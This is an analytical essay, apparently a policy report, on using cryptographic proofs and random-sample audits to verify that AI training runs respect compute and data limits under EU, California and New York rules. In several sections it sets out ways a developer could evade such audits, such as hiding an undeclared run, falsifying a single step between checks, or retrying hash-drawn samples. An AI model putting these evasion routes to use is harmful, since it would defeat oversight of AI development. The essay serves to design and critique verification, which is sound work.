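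Almost all of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with each other. This operation runs 23 to 82 per cent slower in repeatable mode, and the slowdown grows with longer passages. Across a whole training run, the measured slowdown is 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, which would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to a run that costs $100 million. A developer might well accept that, and repeatable runs are also easier to debug.

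In the test, every chip stored a share of the weights and collected the rest when it needed them. Developers of the largest models usually combine this method with *tensor parallelism*, in which several chips each calculate part of the same matrix product. The chips must then add their partial results in every layer, and the order of addition matters here too. In tests on Nvidia's network between chips in one machine, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast way of adding was not repeatable for exchanges above 128 megabytes. The repeatable settings reduced the network's speed by 64 or 89 per cent.

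They estimate that the better of the two could make each step take 6 to 10 per cent longer. They also suggest that the actual slowdown may be small, because chips can calculate while they exchange data. They propose to write a special addition program, which they expect to be as fast as the normal one. Until somebody tests it on a large cluster, the figures for eight chips are only weak evidence about a run on 16,384.

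Hardware faults are harder to prevent. A chip produces a wrong number without warning roughly once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of Llama's size. The statement "every step follows the declared procedure" would then be false even for an honest run.

A regulator could allow a few hundred faulty steps out of a million, but a developer needs only one unchecked step to replace all the weights with those of a model trained elsewhere. Allowing individual wrong numbers would be safer than allowing whole wrong steps. A developer who finds the wrong number by rerunning the step could declare it as an exception and prove that everything else in the step follows from it. The regulator would then limit how many wrong numbers are allowed, and a few hundred of them leave far less room for cheating than a few hundred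 wrong steps. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the statistical problem of telling faults from disguised cheating is unsolved.

### When developers change the plan

The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues requires a developer to commit to the data and the training procedure in advance. Meta could not have done so for Llama 3.1 405B. It reported 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned, and it changed the data mixture several times during training, for example by increasing the share of mathematical text and adding more recent web pages. Developers may also lower the learning rate when the error suddenly rises, or go back to an earlier set of weights and try again.

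Interruptions make the total ambiguous. Suppose a developer saves the weights every 100 steps and a chip fails after step 1,070. The run resumes from step 1,000, so the chips perform 70 steps twice. The chain of weights that leads to the final model includes these steps only once. If the chips repeated 50 steps after each of 466 interruptions, they would perform 23,300 extra steps. At 4 × 10^19 FLOP per step, the extra steps would use about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9 per cent of a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

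These repeated steps add nothing to the model. But when a developer tries five learning rates for 10,000 steps each and continues with the best one, the 40,000 discarded steps help determine which weights are kept. The training record then has several branches, and a proof that follows only the path from the first weights to the last would leave out the discarded ones. To include them, the statement would have to require that every published entry extend an earlier one and that the running total cover all entries.

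Changes of plan are easier to handle. The developer could publish a commitment to each amendment before the first step it applies to. The proof would use the original description up to, say, step 400,000 and the amended one from then on, with the weights at step 400,000 linking the two. New documents would need a new Merkle root and have to pass the same data checks as the old ones. The developer could change the learning rate, the data mixture or the batch size, but not the limit or the counting method.

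Such amendments would be enough for a cap on computing or tokens, because the running total does not depend on how far ahead the developer planned each step. The developer only has to commit to a description of each step before running it, so that it cannot invent one afterwards. Each amendment might also require a new proof that the machines run the new program. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of such a proof at about $1,000 for a first training step with a small batch, so even fifty amendments would be cheap.

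Amendments also work for a ban on a particular training method, because the checking program can examine each new description. They would not work for a rule that requires the developer to follow a plan approved in advance, because proof of following the plan means little if the developer can amend it at any time.

### Routing that depends on the model

In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights used depend on the token. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts. A router scores every expert for each token, and only the highest-scoring experts process that token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, with eight experts selected per layer.

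If every token goes to the same number of experts, the compute total is still predictable, because it does not depend on which experts are chosen. But the proof of a step has to show that the router chose correctly. The developer must commit to the choice for every token in every layer and prove that no rejected expert had a higher score than a chosen one. With 60 layers, eight experts per token and 16 million tokens per step, that is about 7.7 billion choices per step. The description also needs rules for ties and for the extra terms developers add to the error to spread tokens evenly across the experts.

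Rounding causes more trouble in routing tokens to experts than elsewhere. Suppose a chip rounds to two decimal places after each addition, expert 1 has a score of 1.00, and expert 2's score is the sum of 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. A chip that adds from left to right gets 1.00 for expert 2 and, if ties go to the lower-numbered expert, sends the token to expert 1, while a chip that adds the two small numbers first gets 1.01 and sends it to expert 2. The two experts' outputs may be completely different, so allowing for small errors doesn't solve the problem. The developer has to either make the run exactly repeatable or take the recorded choices as given and prove only that each was nearly the best.

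### Training on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a scoring rule or another model rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The model writes this training text during the run, so the developer cannot commit to it in advance.

When a model trains on its own scored answers, the developer can still commit to the process that produces them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what the statement to be proved would have to add. The developer commits to the random seed and the settings for generating text, then proves that the committed weights produce the recorded answers from that seed. If a fixed rule determines the score, such as whether a program passes its tests, the statement includes that rule. If another model gives the scores, that model's training needs its own record. Many methods also compare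 the new model with an older version and cut off updates that are too large, and the proof has to cover both operations.

Committed amendments would not replace any of this, because new training text appears at every step. But the procedure for producing that text can stay the same, so the statement can be fixed in advance even though the data cannot. The proof becomes longer, and repeatability matters more because one different token can change the rest of an answer. If the model searches the web or uses other software while it answers, the developer must record the replies as additional inputs. A proof can show that the model received those replies, but not that they came from the web.

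The compute total also becomes harder to predict, because the compute each step uses now depends on the length of the answers as well as on the architecture and batch size. An answer of 20,000 tokens takes at least 40 times as much compute as one of 500. A running counter can still track the total if the proof covers the length of every answer.

The compute count also has to include the answers that the developer throws away. If generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, then generating 100 equally long answers takes 200 units of compute, and training on the best ten takes 60. The total is 260 units, of which a count of only the training updates would include 60.

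### What the laws count

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is a general-purpose AI model, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether it exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold for a model with systemic risk, they count all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including compute used to generate answers they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

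The cumulative total also includes fine-tuning and the training of any other model whose weights the developer merges into the new one. The Commission leaves out several other kinds of computing:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing that does not improve the model
- experiments that fail or that only teach the researchers something
- training a larger model whose knowledge the developer transfers to a smaller one
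- training the models that give scores in reinforcement learning
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

The guidelines do not mention training steps that a developer repeats after a crash or abandons to try a better learning rate. These steps resemble failed experiments, but they are part of the run.

In a hypothetical run, a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights. Part of the training data comes from the developer's own unreleased model, which has 400 billion weights. That model wrote 3 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the developer kept the best tenth.

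| Work | FLOP | Direct count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 13 trillion tokens | 7.8 × 10^24 | included | included |
| Fine-tuning on 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.3 × 10^24 | included | included |
| Generating the synthetic text | 2.4 × 10^24 | left out | included |
| Failed experiments | 1.0 × 10^24 | left out | left out |
| Total | 11.5 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^24 | 10.5 × 10^24 |

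The run stays below 10^25 FLOP by the direct count but exceeds it by the cumulative count, which is the one that applies to that threshold. If the developer counted only the synthetic text it kept, the total would be about 8.3 × 10^24, again below the threshold. The permitted margin of error is 30 per cent, which is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the direct total of 8.1 × 10^24, so a developer who reported that total would be within the margin of the true cumulative figure. Leaving out the synthetic text would break the rules, but the size of the error alone would not prove a breach.

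The method of measurement can have the same effect. The Commission allows developers to calculate the total from the architecture or to estimate it from the number of chips, the running time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they reached. Many developers save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, which adds two operations per weight per token. A meter on the chips would then show 10.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and fine-tuning instead of 8.1 × 10^24. The Commission does not require developers to count these repetitions, so a proof based on meters would have to subtract them.

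California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or a margin of error. If the invented run were ten times as large, its total would be 8.1 × 10^25 operations without the synthetic text and 1.05 × 10^26 with it, and the statute does not specify which total to use. California also counts operations on whole numbers, whereas the EU counts only floating-point operations, so a literal reading of the EU threshold would hardly cover a model trained entirely in whole numbers, the arithmetic that suits proofs best.

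The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that exceeded the same threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing, counting only the final training run. It also covered cheaper models if the developer had made them by transferring knowledge from a model above the threshold. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

These definitions may change during a long run. The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models, then raised it to 10^23 after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing the compute thresholds was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act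 News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^23 in July.

### Could a regulator fix the format?

A regulator could fix the statement by writing the equivalent of an election manifest. It would publish a file format for training records, a list of permitted operations with how much each counts toward the limit, and rules for rounding, restarts and synthetic data. A developer would use the version in force when the run began, just as each election has its own manifest. The statement to prove would then be that a record in this format adds up to no more than the limit.

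There is a good case for a standard format, because a proof needs a definition that everyone uses, even if it is not the best measure of a model's abilities. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for those abilities. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, also identifies a need for standard methods of measuring training compute. The public checking program of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would already provide much of such a format, and developers could adapt their software to it.

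The format would settle the arithmetic, the treatment of restarts and the choice between counting 10 samples or 100. It would help less where the Commission's definition depends on the purpose of a calculation. A model that answers 10,000 questions as a test performs the same operations as one that answers them to produce training text, but the developer counts the computation only in the second case. Only the developer's own label distinguishes the two cases in a record, and a proof can show only that the labelled figures add up.

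Some exemptions also depend on facts outside the run. If the developer in the example above published the synthetic text, the computing that produced it would apparently no longer count. The cumulative total would fall from 10.5 × 10^24 to 8.1 × 10^24, although the model had not changed.

A regulator could avoid such labels by counting every operation on every listed chip, including tests and failed experiments. In the example, the total would be at least 11.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the regulator would have to raise the limit to treat the developer the same way. Counting everything would also discourage safety testing, because each test would use up part of the allowance. Alternatively, the regulator could count only updates to the weights, which a proof can identify from the operations themselves. Developers could then move work into generating and selecting data, where it would not count.

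Either rule would give a developer a fixed statement to prove, but about a cruder quantity than the one the Commission chose. The Commission wrote that it could not feasibly list everything to count, because training methods vary so much and change so quickly. Instead, it relies on a general principle and can question developers about how they applied it. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In such a request, an official can ask, for example, why a developer labelled 3 trillion tokens as a failed experiment.

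## Proving a random sample of the training steps

Proving every step takes far too much computation, but an auditor can ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen steps after the developer has committed to a record of all of them. Two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, worked this way, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a detailed plan for applying the method to pre-training a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. They have measured part of its effect on training speed but have not yet built the proof system.

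### From the first commitment to the last challenge

Before training, the developer commits to the private description of a training step, the dataset, the starting weights and its promises, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The auditor also publishes a commitment to a secret random number, the audit seed, which will later determine which parts of the run to check.

The first proof covers a single training step. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step from the starting weights and proves that this step followed the description. The developer cannot prepare the answer in advance because it doesn't know which documents the auditor will pick. The proof shows that the description matches a program the developer's machines actually run, but it shows nothing about later steps.

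During training, the chips hash six tables of numbers per layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the three tables that attention works with, and the table that attention produces. Devices on the cables between the machines hash the traffic. The hashes for each step go into a chain:

A_t = hash(A_(t−1), C_t, N_t, t)

Here C_t is a commitment to the tables and weights of step t, and N_t is the hash of its network traffic. Each link depends on all the earlier ones, so a developer who later changes step 500 also changes the last link. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link, which fixes the record, and only then reveals the audit seed. A public formula turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and positions to check.

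Suppose the list includes step 41,207 and, within it, row 912 and column 7,004 of a matrix product in layer 60. The developer loads the weights it saved at that step and reruns the step on ordinary chips. It then gives the proof program the row of inputs, the column of weights and the result. The program checks that all three belong to the committed tables and recomputes the result using the same rounding as the chips. That takes 16,384 multiplications and additions, or about 1.5 million constraints. The auditor learns that the check passed without seeing the numbers.

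The program repeats this for 4,605 random results from the same product. If at least 1 per cent of the results are false, the chance that the sample contains only correct ones is at most

0.99^4,605 ≈ 8 × 10^-21.

Each attention result takes so much computation to check that the plan samples only 500, which raises this chance to 0.7 per cent. Sampling would almost always miss a single false number among the 34 million in a product.

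In the last part of the design, each step's proof is supposed to carry forward a running total of compute. With sampling, most steps have no proof, so the proof for step 41,207, for example, has no proven total to start from. The developer can easily fix this by using the private description to prove the whole sum in a separate proof. For a run of 100,000 steps, that proof needs at most 10 million constraints, which takes about ten seconds on one chip.

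### Measured slowdowns and estimated proof costs

The plan would slow training by 2 to 10 per cent, adding $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million run. Most of the slowdown comes from making the run repeatable, which has been measured at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, and the rest comes from hashing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown from a simple hashing program at 1.6 to 3.3 per cent and expect an optimised one to reduce it to 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. With the simple program, the total slowdown would be about 3 to 12 per cent. Nobody has tested repeatable training or the hashing on a cluster of Llama's size.

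All the proof costs are estimates. They assume 90 constraints per multiply-add, a million constraints per second per chip and $2 per chip-hour. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that the assumed speed may be optimistic. For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest this mix of challenges:

| What the developer proves | Constraints | Cost of one | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | up to 2 × 10^10 | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
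| One layer, forward or backward | 1 × 10^11 | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 6 × 10^11 | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 2.6 × 10^13 | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, about 0.33 per cent of a $100 million budget, and covers only ten full steps. Checking 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million.

The "full step" in this estimate is also much smaller than a real one. It covers 2,048 tokens, whereas most of Llama's steps covered 16 million, about 7,800 times as many. The cost does not grow 7,800-fold, because the auditor can still sample 4,605 results per product. But each entry in the gradient of a weight table is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so checking one entry takes 16 million multiply-adds instead of 2,048. Each of the 126 layers has seven weight tables, so these entries alone need

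4,605 × 7 × 126 × (16 × 10^6) × 90 ≈ 5.8 × 10^15 constraints.

That would cost about $3 million per step.

The auditor could instead select one group of 2,048 tokens within a step, which is what the $14,000 pays for. This catches cheating that affects most groups, but the step's gradient is the sum of the gradients from all 7,800 groups. A developer could give that sum any value by falsifying the gradient from a single group, and the auditor would probably pick a different group.

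Some other figures in the plan need correcting. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking every operation for 2,048 tokens, without sampling, would take 5.5 × 10^18 constraints. Each weight takes part in three multiply-adds per token, so the number should be about

3 × (405 × 10^9) × 2,048 × 90 ≈ 2.2 × 10^17.

Sampling therefore cuts the cost of the proof by a factor of about 8,600, not 82,000 as they write. They calculated the $14,000 separately, so it doesn't change. With a small batch, the first-step proof is more likely to cost $10,000 or more than the $1,000 they expect, because by their breakdown at least three-quarters of the cost stays the same when the batch shrinks.

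The Merkle paths may be the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate, which assumes that one path can open an entire row or column. If every number needed its own path, opening the 32,768 numbers behind a single result would take about 49 million constraints, compared with 1.5 million for the arithmetic. The developer would therefore have to build the trees around whole rows and columns, and the proof would have to hash each row it opens.

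Even with sampling, the proofs are extremely slow. Training on 2,048 tokens takes about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, or 12 seconds on one chip. Proving it would take 26 million chip-seconds, about two million times as long. The plan is feasible only because the auditor requests proofs for so little of the run. The mix above includes full proofs for ten of the roughly 7.6 billion groups of 2,048 tokens in Llama's training.

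### The 36-month forecast

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow 36 months, or until the middle of 2029, for a deployable proof of concept. Their forecast covers only the pre-training of models that use all their weights for every token. It also depends on progress on several of the 13 open problems they list, three of which matter most. Engineers need a repeatable version of attention that slows its backward pass by less than 5 per cent, and a reliable way to match network traffic to the numbers the developer committed to. Cryptographers need a working proof of backpropagation, the calculation in the backward pass.

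The proof of backpropagation is the riskiest of the three. For a model with at least a million weights, nobody has demonstrated one in the chips' native floating-point arithmetic, with gradients that match the chips' results to the last digit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make this claim without limiting it to floating-point arithmetic, but the zkDL proofs by Sun and colleagues, which use whole numbers, had already covered the forward and backward passes for ten times as many weights. If a floating-point proof turns out to be impossible, the protocol will need a new design.

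*Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (Manifund, 2026), a funding application by one of the plan's co-authors, says the most likely failure is that every protocol will be either robust but too expensive or affordable but open to attack. The gap between $14,000 for one group of tokens and $3 million for a real step shows how this could happen. The 36 months are therefore best read as a target, because the research programme has not yet produced a protocol that is both robust and affordable.

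### What a sample catches

Suppose a share s of the steps is false and the auditor checks n random steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add up the ways in which the false record could still pass:

chance of passing ≤ (1 − s)^n + n × m + ε

The first term is the chance that the auditor picks only correct steps. In the second, m is the chance that the auditor picks a false step but samples only correct numbers within it. The last term, ε, covers failures of the cryptography, such as a forged signature, a guessed audit seed or a false proof that passes. With 1 per cent of the steps false and 1,000 checked, the first term is

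0.99^1,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^-5,

or about 1 in 23,000.

If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the same 1,000 checks have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. With one false step in a run of 1.2 million, the chance falls below 0.1 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to detect bulk cheating, not as a guarantee that every step is correct.

A developer who wants to exceed a compute limit usually has to falsify many training steps. At 4 × 10^19 FLOP per step, one extra step adds only 0.0004 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP limit, so exceeding the limit by 10 per cent takes 25,000 extra steps' worth of computing. If the developer hides this computing by training a larger model than declared, every step is false. If it uses larger batches than declared, the gradients are wrong at every step. A few well-chosen checks would expose either method. If it takes one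 unrecorded step after every ten recorded ones, about a tenth of the recorded updates are false, and 50 checks of full updates would miss all of them only about once in 200 attempts.

The odds are similarly good for a limit on data. Suppose a developer trains on a times as much data as it committed to, so that only one in a of the documents in its batches is on the committed list. The auditor opens Q random positions in the batches and asks for a proof that each document is on the list. All of them pass with probability a^−Q, so the chance of detection is

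1 − a^−Q.

If the developer used ten times as much data as declared, two data openings give a 99 per cent chance of detecting it. The same chance requires seven openings if the developer used twice as much data, and 49 if it used 10 per cent more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would cost $15,000 to $25,000 to check a compute limit with a package that includes the first-step proof, about ten data openings and a count of the training steps.

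A developer could also concentrate the cheating between two recorded steps, either by running all 25,000 extra steps there or by replacing the weights with those of a model trained elsewhere. Either way, only one recorded update is false, and 1,000 checks would probably miss it. Sampling catches excess computing that is spread across the record, but to catch computing hidden in a single gap, the auditor needs evidence from outside the record, such as the network devices' count of exchanges between machines.

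Proving every step would also close the gap, but at $14,000 per proof, proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, even if each proof covered only 2,048 tokens.

A low chance of detection may still deter a developer if the penalty is high enough. MIRI applies a rule from cryptography to rival states that want to cheat secretly. Under this rule, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 1 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be more than 100 times the gain. A company that expected to gain $1 billion from a hidden run would have to face a loss of more than $100 billion.

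The 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors expected in a run of Llama's size make the odds worse. If each affects a different step out of 100,000, then 1,000 random checks will hit one to ten faulty steps on average. Even an honest developer will fail those checks, because rerunning the step will not reproduce the error and the results will not match the committed hashes.

If the auditor therefore tolerates up to ten failures, a developer with 1 per cent of its steps false would fail ten checks on average and pass the audit about 58 per cent of the time, instead of once in 23,000. The auditor would have to investigate each failure, for instance by asking the developer to show that a single wrong number explains it. MIRI argues that the parties should agree on the procedure for this in advance. Otherwise a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or the agreement can collapse over false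 alarms.

### Who draws the sample

All these odds assume that the developer cannot influence the sample. A developer who knew the audit seed during training could falsify only steps that the audit would not check. The auditor's commitment prevents this by keeping the seed secret until the record is frozen. It also stops the auditor from changing the seed afterwards to target a particular step.

The Fiat–Shamir transform would let a hash of the finished record choose the steps, so the developer could produce the whole proof without an auditor. But the developer could also retry in private until the hash chose a sample with no false step, as with a hash-drawn sample of documents. If 1 per cent of the steps were false and 1,000 were checked, this would take about 23,000 attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make in seconds.

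A live auditor solves this problem by drawing the sample after the record is frozen. Outsiders can check that the seed matches the auditor's earlier commitment and that it produces the sampled steps, but not that the auditor kept it secret from the developer. Several auditors could each commit to a seed and then combine the seeds, so that the sample stays unpredictable as long as one auditor is honest. Two rival states could each supply an auditor.

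With a public random beacon, nobody would have to trust an auditor to keep the choice of steps secret. The beacon publishes random numbers that nobody can predict before a stated time and anyone can verify afterwards. The developer freezes its record before that time, and the beacon's next number selects the steps. The rules must allow only one frozen record per run, because a developer with several versions could submit whichever one would pass on the selected steps.

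The remaining option is to keep the hash and enlarge the sample until a developer has no realistic chance of getting a favourable one by retrying. To reduce that chance to 1 in 2^128 per attempt, the auditor would need about 8,800 checks instead of 1,000. At $14,000 each, they would cost $124 million, more than the training run. Cruder checks would still be affordable. If a developer used 10 per cent more data than it committed to, about 930 openings, at no more than $12 each, would give the same protection. However, no practical sample would reliably find a single false step.

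The timing of the draw also determines how much the developer has to store. Llama's weights take 810 gigabytes per step, so keeping them for 100,000 steps would take 81,000 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest storing only the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes but covers only ten minutes of a run like Llama's. If the update rule keeps two running averages for each weight, at four bytes each, the developer must store another 3.2 terabytes per step to rerun the update.

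Because the window is so short, the auditor has to freeze each stretch of the record, draw the sample and receive the answers during training, before the developer deletes the data. Alternatively, the developer can keep occasional snapshots and rerun the training from the nearest one, provided the rerun matches the original exactly. If the developer cannot answer a challenge, the auditor must count that as a failure rather than draw again. Otherwise the developer could delete the data for every false step and get a new sample whenever one of those steps was drawn.

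### Can an AI auditor do without non-interactive proofs?

A live auditor is practical for AI training because only a few developers train the largest models, and an inspector could follow each run. Over a run of about 67 days, 1,000 challenges would mean about one every hour and a half. Elections need non-interactive proofs because officials cannot question millions of voters individually, and because observers want to check the ballots without trusting the officials. In AI training, outsiders can also check how the steps were drawn if the draw uses a randomness beacon or several independent seeds.

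With a live draw, the design still uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, because each individual proof uses a hash to generate the random questions inside the proof system. This lets the auditor pass the proof on to others, but it makes the result depend on the security of the transform.

Cryptographers had proved that the transform is safe if the hash behaves like a perfectly random function, which no real hash does. Until 2025, the known counterexamples were artificial proof systems that researchers had built to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a standard system that companies had used in practice. Whatever hash the system used, they could construct a program for which the system accepted a proof of a false result. They could also rewrite any program so that it gave the same outputs but allowed such false proofs, so testing the outputs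 would not reveal the danger.

Experts disagree about how serious this is. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to break real systems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), Justin Thaler of Georgetown University is more worried in the near term about ordinary programming errors. Ran Canetti of Boston University considers the attack serious because programmers often adapt code for different machines, and someone could slip in a malicious version.

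Good evidence supports Thaler's concern. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 75 implementations and found 36 cases, across 12 proof systems, of the weak transform that had made Helios vulnerable. In two blockchain systems, the flaw would have let an attacker create unlimited money.

The 2025 attack does not directly apply to the plan of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which uses a different kind of proof system. Their checking program is also public and the same for every developer, so developers cannot substitute their own. The auditor would still need to control how programmers write and compile it, since a malicious version could behave normally in every test. The fixes that Quanta Magazine describes would be hard to apply here because they require the checked program to be simpler than the hash, and a program that checks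 training has to compute many hashes itself.

If there were only a few developers to check, an auditor could avoid the transform by asking the random questions inside each proof as well. The auditor could also accept a larger chance of error, perhaps one in a trillion, because the developer could no longer retry in private. This would take more rounds of messages, and it would convince only those who trusted that the auditor's questions were random. That may be enough for a national regulator, and rival states could each question the developer separately.

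## Computing that the declared record leaves out

A proof of training, whether it covers every step or a sample, starts from a record that the developer supplies. If the developer leaves a run out of the record, the auditor has no commitments to open and no steps to sample for that run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their protocol as proving conformance to "a declared training-execution relation". The protocol does not prove that the developer declared everything.

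### Why a proof about the record cannot rule out another run

The argument that this gap is permanent has three premises:

1. A validity proof shows that the developer knows secret values that fit the public record.
2. A limit also requires that the developer did nothing else that counts towards it.
3. No proof about the record alone can show that the developer did nothing else.

If all three are true, a validity proof cannot establish that a developer kept to a limit.

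The third premise follows from comparing two developers. Developer A trains one model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and records the run. Developer B does the same, but also trains a second model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on other chips without recording it. Both hold the same secret values for the recorded run, so they can publish the same commitments and proof. A checker who sees only the record and the proof has to treat them alike. An honest developer must be able to pass, so the checker must accept A's proof and therefore B's.

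The checker could not tell the two developers apart even if both disclosed the weights, data and code of the recorded run. A faster or more secure proof system would not help either.

Elections avoid the problem because uncounted ballots don't affect the result, whereas an undeclared training run still yields a working model.

In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the first-step proof and the network devices also show that real machines did the work. This is consistent with the first premise, because the extra assurance comes from the auditor's choice of documents and from the devices, which are not part of the developer's record. The assurance also mainly supports the origin claim, and Developer B's machines did carry out the recorded run.

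The second premise depends on how legislators write the rule. They could require a proof only for models that a company offers to customers. The company could then not legally sell an undeclared model, so the model would resemble an uncounted ballot, at least on the market. But a company can also use a model internally, for example to write software or do research. One of MIRI's sample rules for an international agreement would therefore require approval before any AI system is deployed, even internally. Checking that a company uses no unapproved model internally again requires evidence that something did not happen.

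A developer could also try to get around the third premise by recording everything that all its chips did. A proof could then cover the whole record, including tests and failed experiments. But it could not show that the developer has no other chips, so someone would still have to count the developer's chips.

### What a released model can owe to earlier computing

The comparison of the two developers doesn't rule out a narrower claim, in which the limit applies to one released model. The proof shows that the declared steps turned certain starting weights into exactly the weights of this model. A second run in another building doesn't change those weights. The proof therefore seems to bound the computing used to produce this model, whatever else the developer did.

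The bound holds only if the inputs to the declared steps did not depend on large amounts of earlier computing. The starting weights, the training text and the settings can all be products of such computing.

The clearest example is the computing used to produce the starting weights. The developer's commitment fixes these weights but doesn't show where they came from. If an undeclared run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP produced them, a declared total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP leaves out most of the computing behind the model.

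The statement would have to add that a public procedure generated the starting weights from a public seed. To keep the developer from choosing the seed, it should come from a random beacon after the developer has committed to the architecture. The procedure would hash the seed with 1 to get the first weight, with 2 to get the second, and so on, converting each hash into a small random number. Any running averages that the update rule stores would have to start at zero.

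Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this check to a later upgrade, V8. It still needs exact definitions of the initialisation methods, an exact procedure for sampling from a normal distribution, a standard order for storing the weights, and rules for converting between number formats. Without these details, two correct implementations could produce slightly different weights from the same seed, and the Merkle roots would not match.

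The check looks affordable. If generating each weight takes one hash, one logarithm and one square root, their figures imply about 525 constraints per weight. For Llama 3.1 405B that makes

525 × (405 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^14 constraints,

or about $120,000 at their assumed speed and price. This leaves out the Merkle tree, but the developer would need the proof only once per run.

Many runs continue from an existing model, so they can't start from a random seed. If the existing model has its own proof of training, the statement can allow this by starting the running total at that model's proven total. In the example above, the total would start at 3 × 10^25 and end at 3.8 × 10^25.

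A model trained on a stronger model's answers gains some of that model's knowledge, so it benefits from computing that its own declared record leaves out. A proof can show that a batch contained certain tokens, but not who or what wrote them. One solution is to require that every document belong to an archive whose Merkle root was public before a certain date. If the date is early enough, the archive contains no text from powerful models, but it also contains no information about later events for the new model to learn.

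Alternatively, the developer could prove which committed model wrote each synthetic document and add the computing used to write it. The rule would then have to specify whether to add the computing used to train that model as well. If a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train wrote text for ten smaller models, a regulator could add all of that computing, a tenth of it or none of it to each smaller model's total. A proof can apply any of these conventions but can't show which is right. The rule would have to settle the same question for a classifier that selected the training documents, because training the classifier also took computing.

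The settings of a run are harder to account for. A developer may have tried a thousand combinations of learning rate, batch size and data mixture before choosing one. Recording a choice among 1,024 combinations takes only ten bits, and those bits don't show how much computing went into the search. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a manifest that fixes the update rule, the learning-rate schedule, the order of the examples and the position of the trainable tables in the model. The proof shows that the run followed the manifest, but not how the developer arrived at it.

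A regulator could require developers to use settings from a public table, but this would prevent them from using better ones. It could also require them to count their trial runs, but developers could leave these out of the record, as they could any other runs. There is a good case for not counting trial runs at all, because every current method builds on years of earlier experiments, many by other organisations, and nobody could divide that computing fairly among the models that benefit from it.

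| Input | What the statement would fix | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A public seed and procedure, or an earlier model with a proven total | Exact rules for generating and storing the weights |
| Training text | An archive from before a certain date, or a proven writer with a counted cost | How much of the writer's own training to count |
| Settings | A public table, or declared trial runs | Trial runs that nobody declared |

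With all these additions, a proof would show that a model can be computed from a public seed, dated text and public settings in at most L operations. That is a real bound on the model, and other runs by the same developer would not weaken it. But these requirements would exclude much of current practice, including training on synthetic text from a model that has no such proof. The bound would also apply only to models for which a developer supplies a proof.

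### Limits on ability instead of computing

A regulator could ignore a model's history and limit what the model can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

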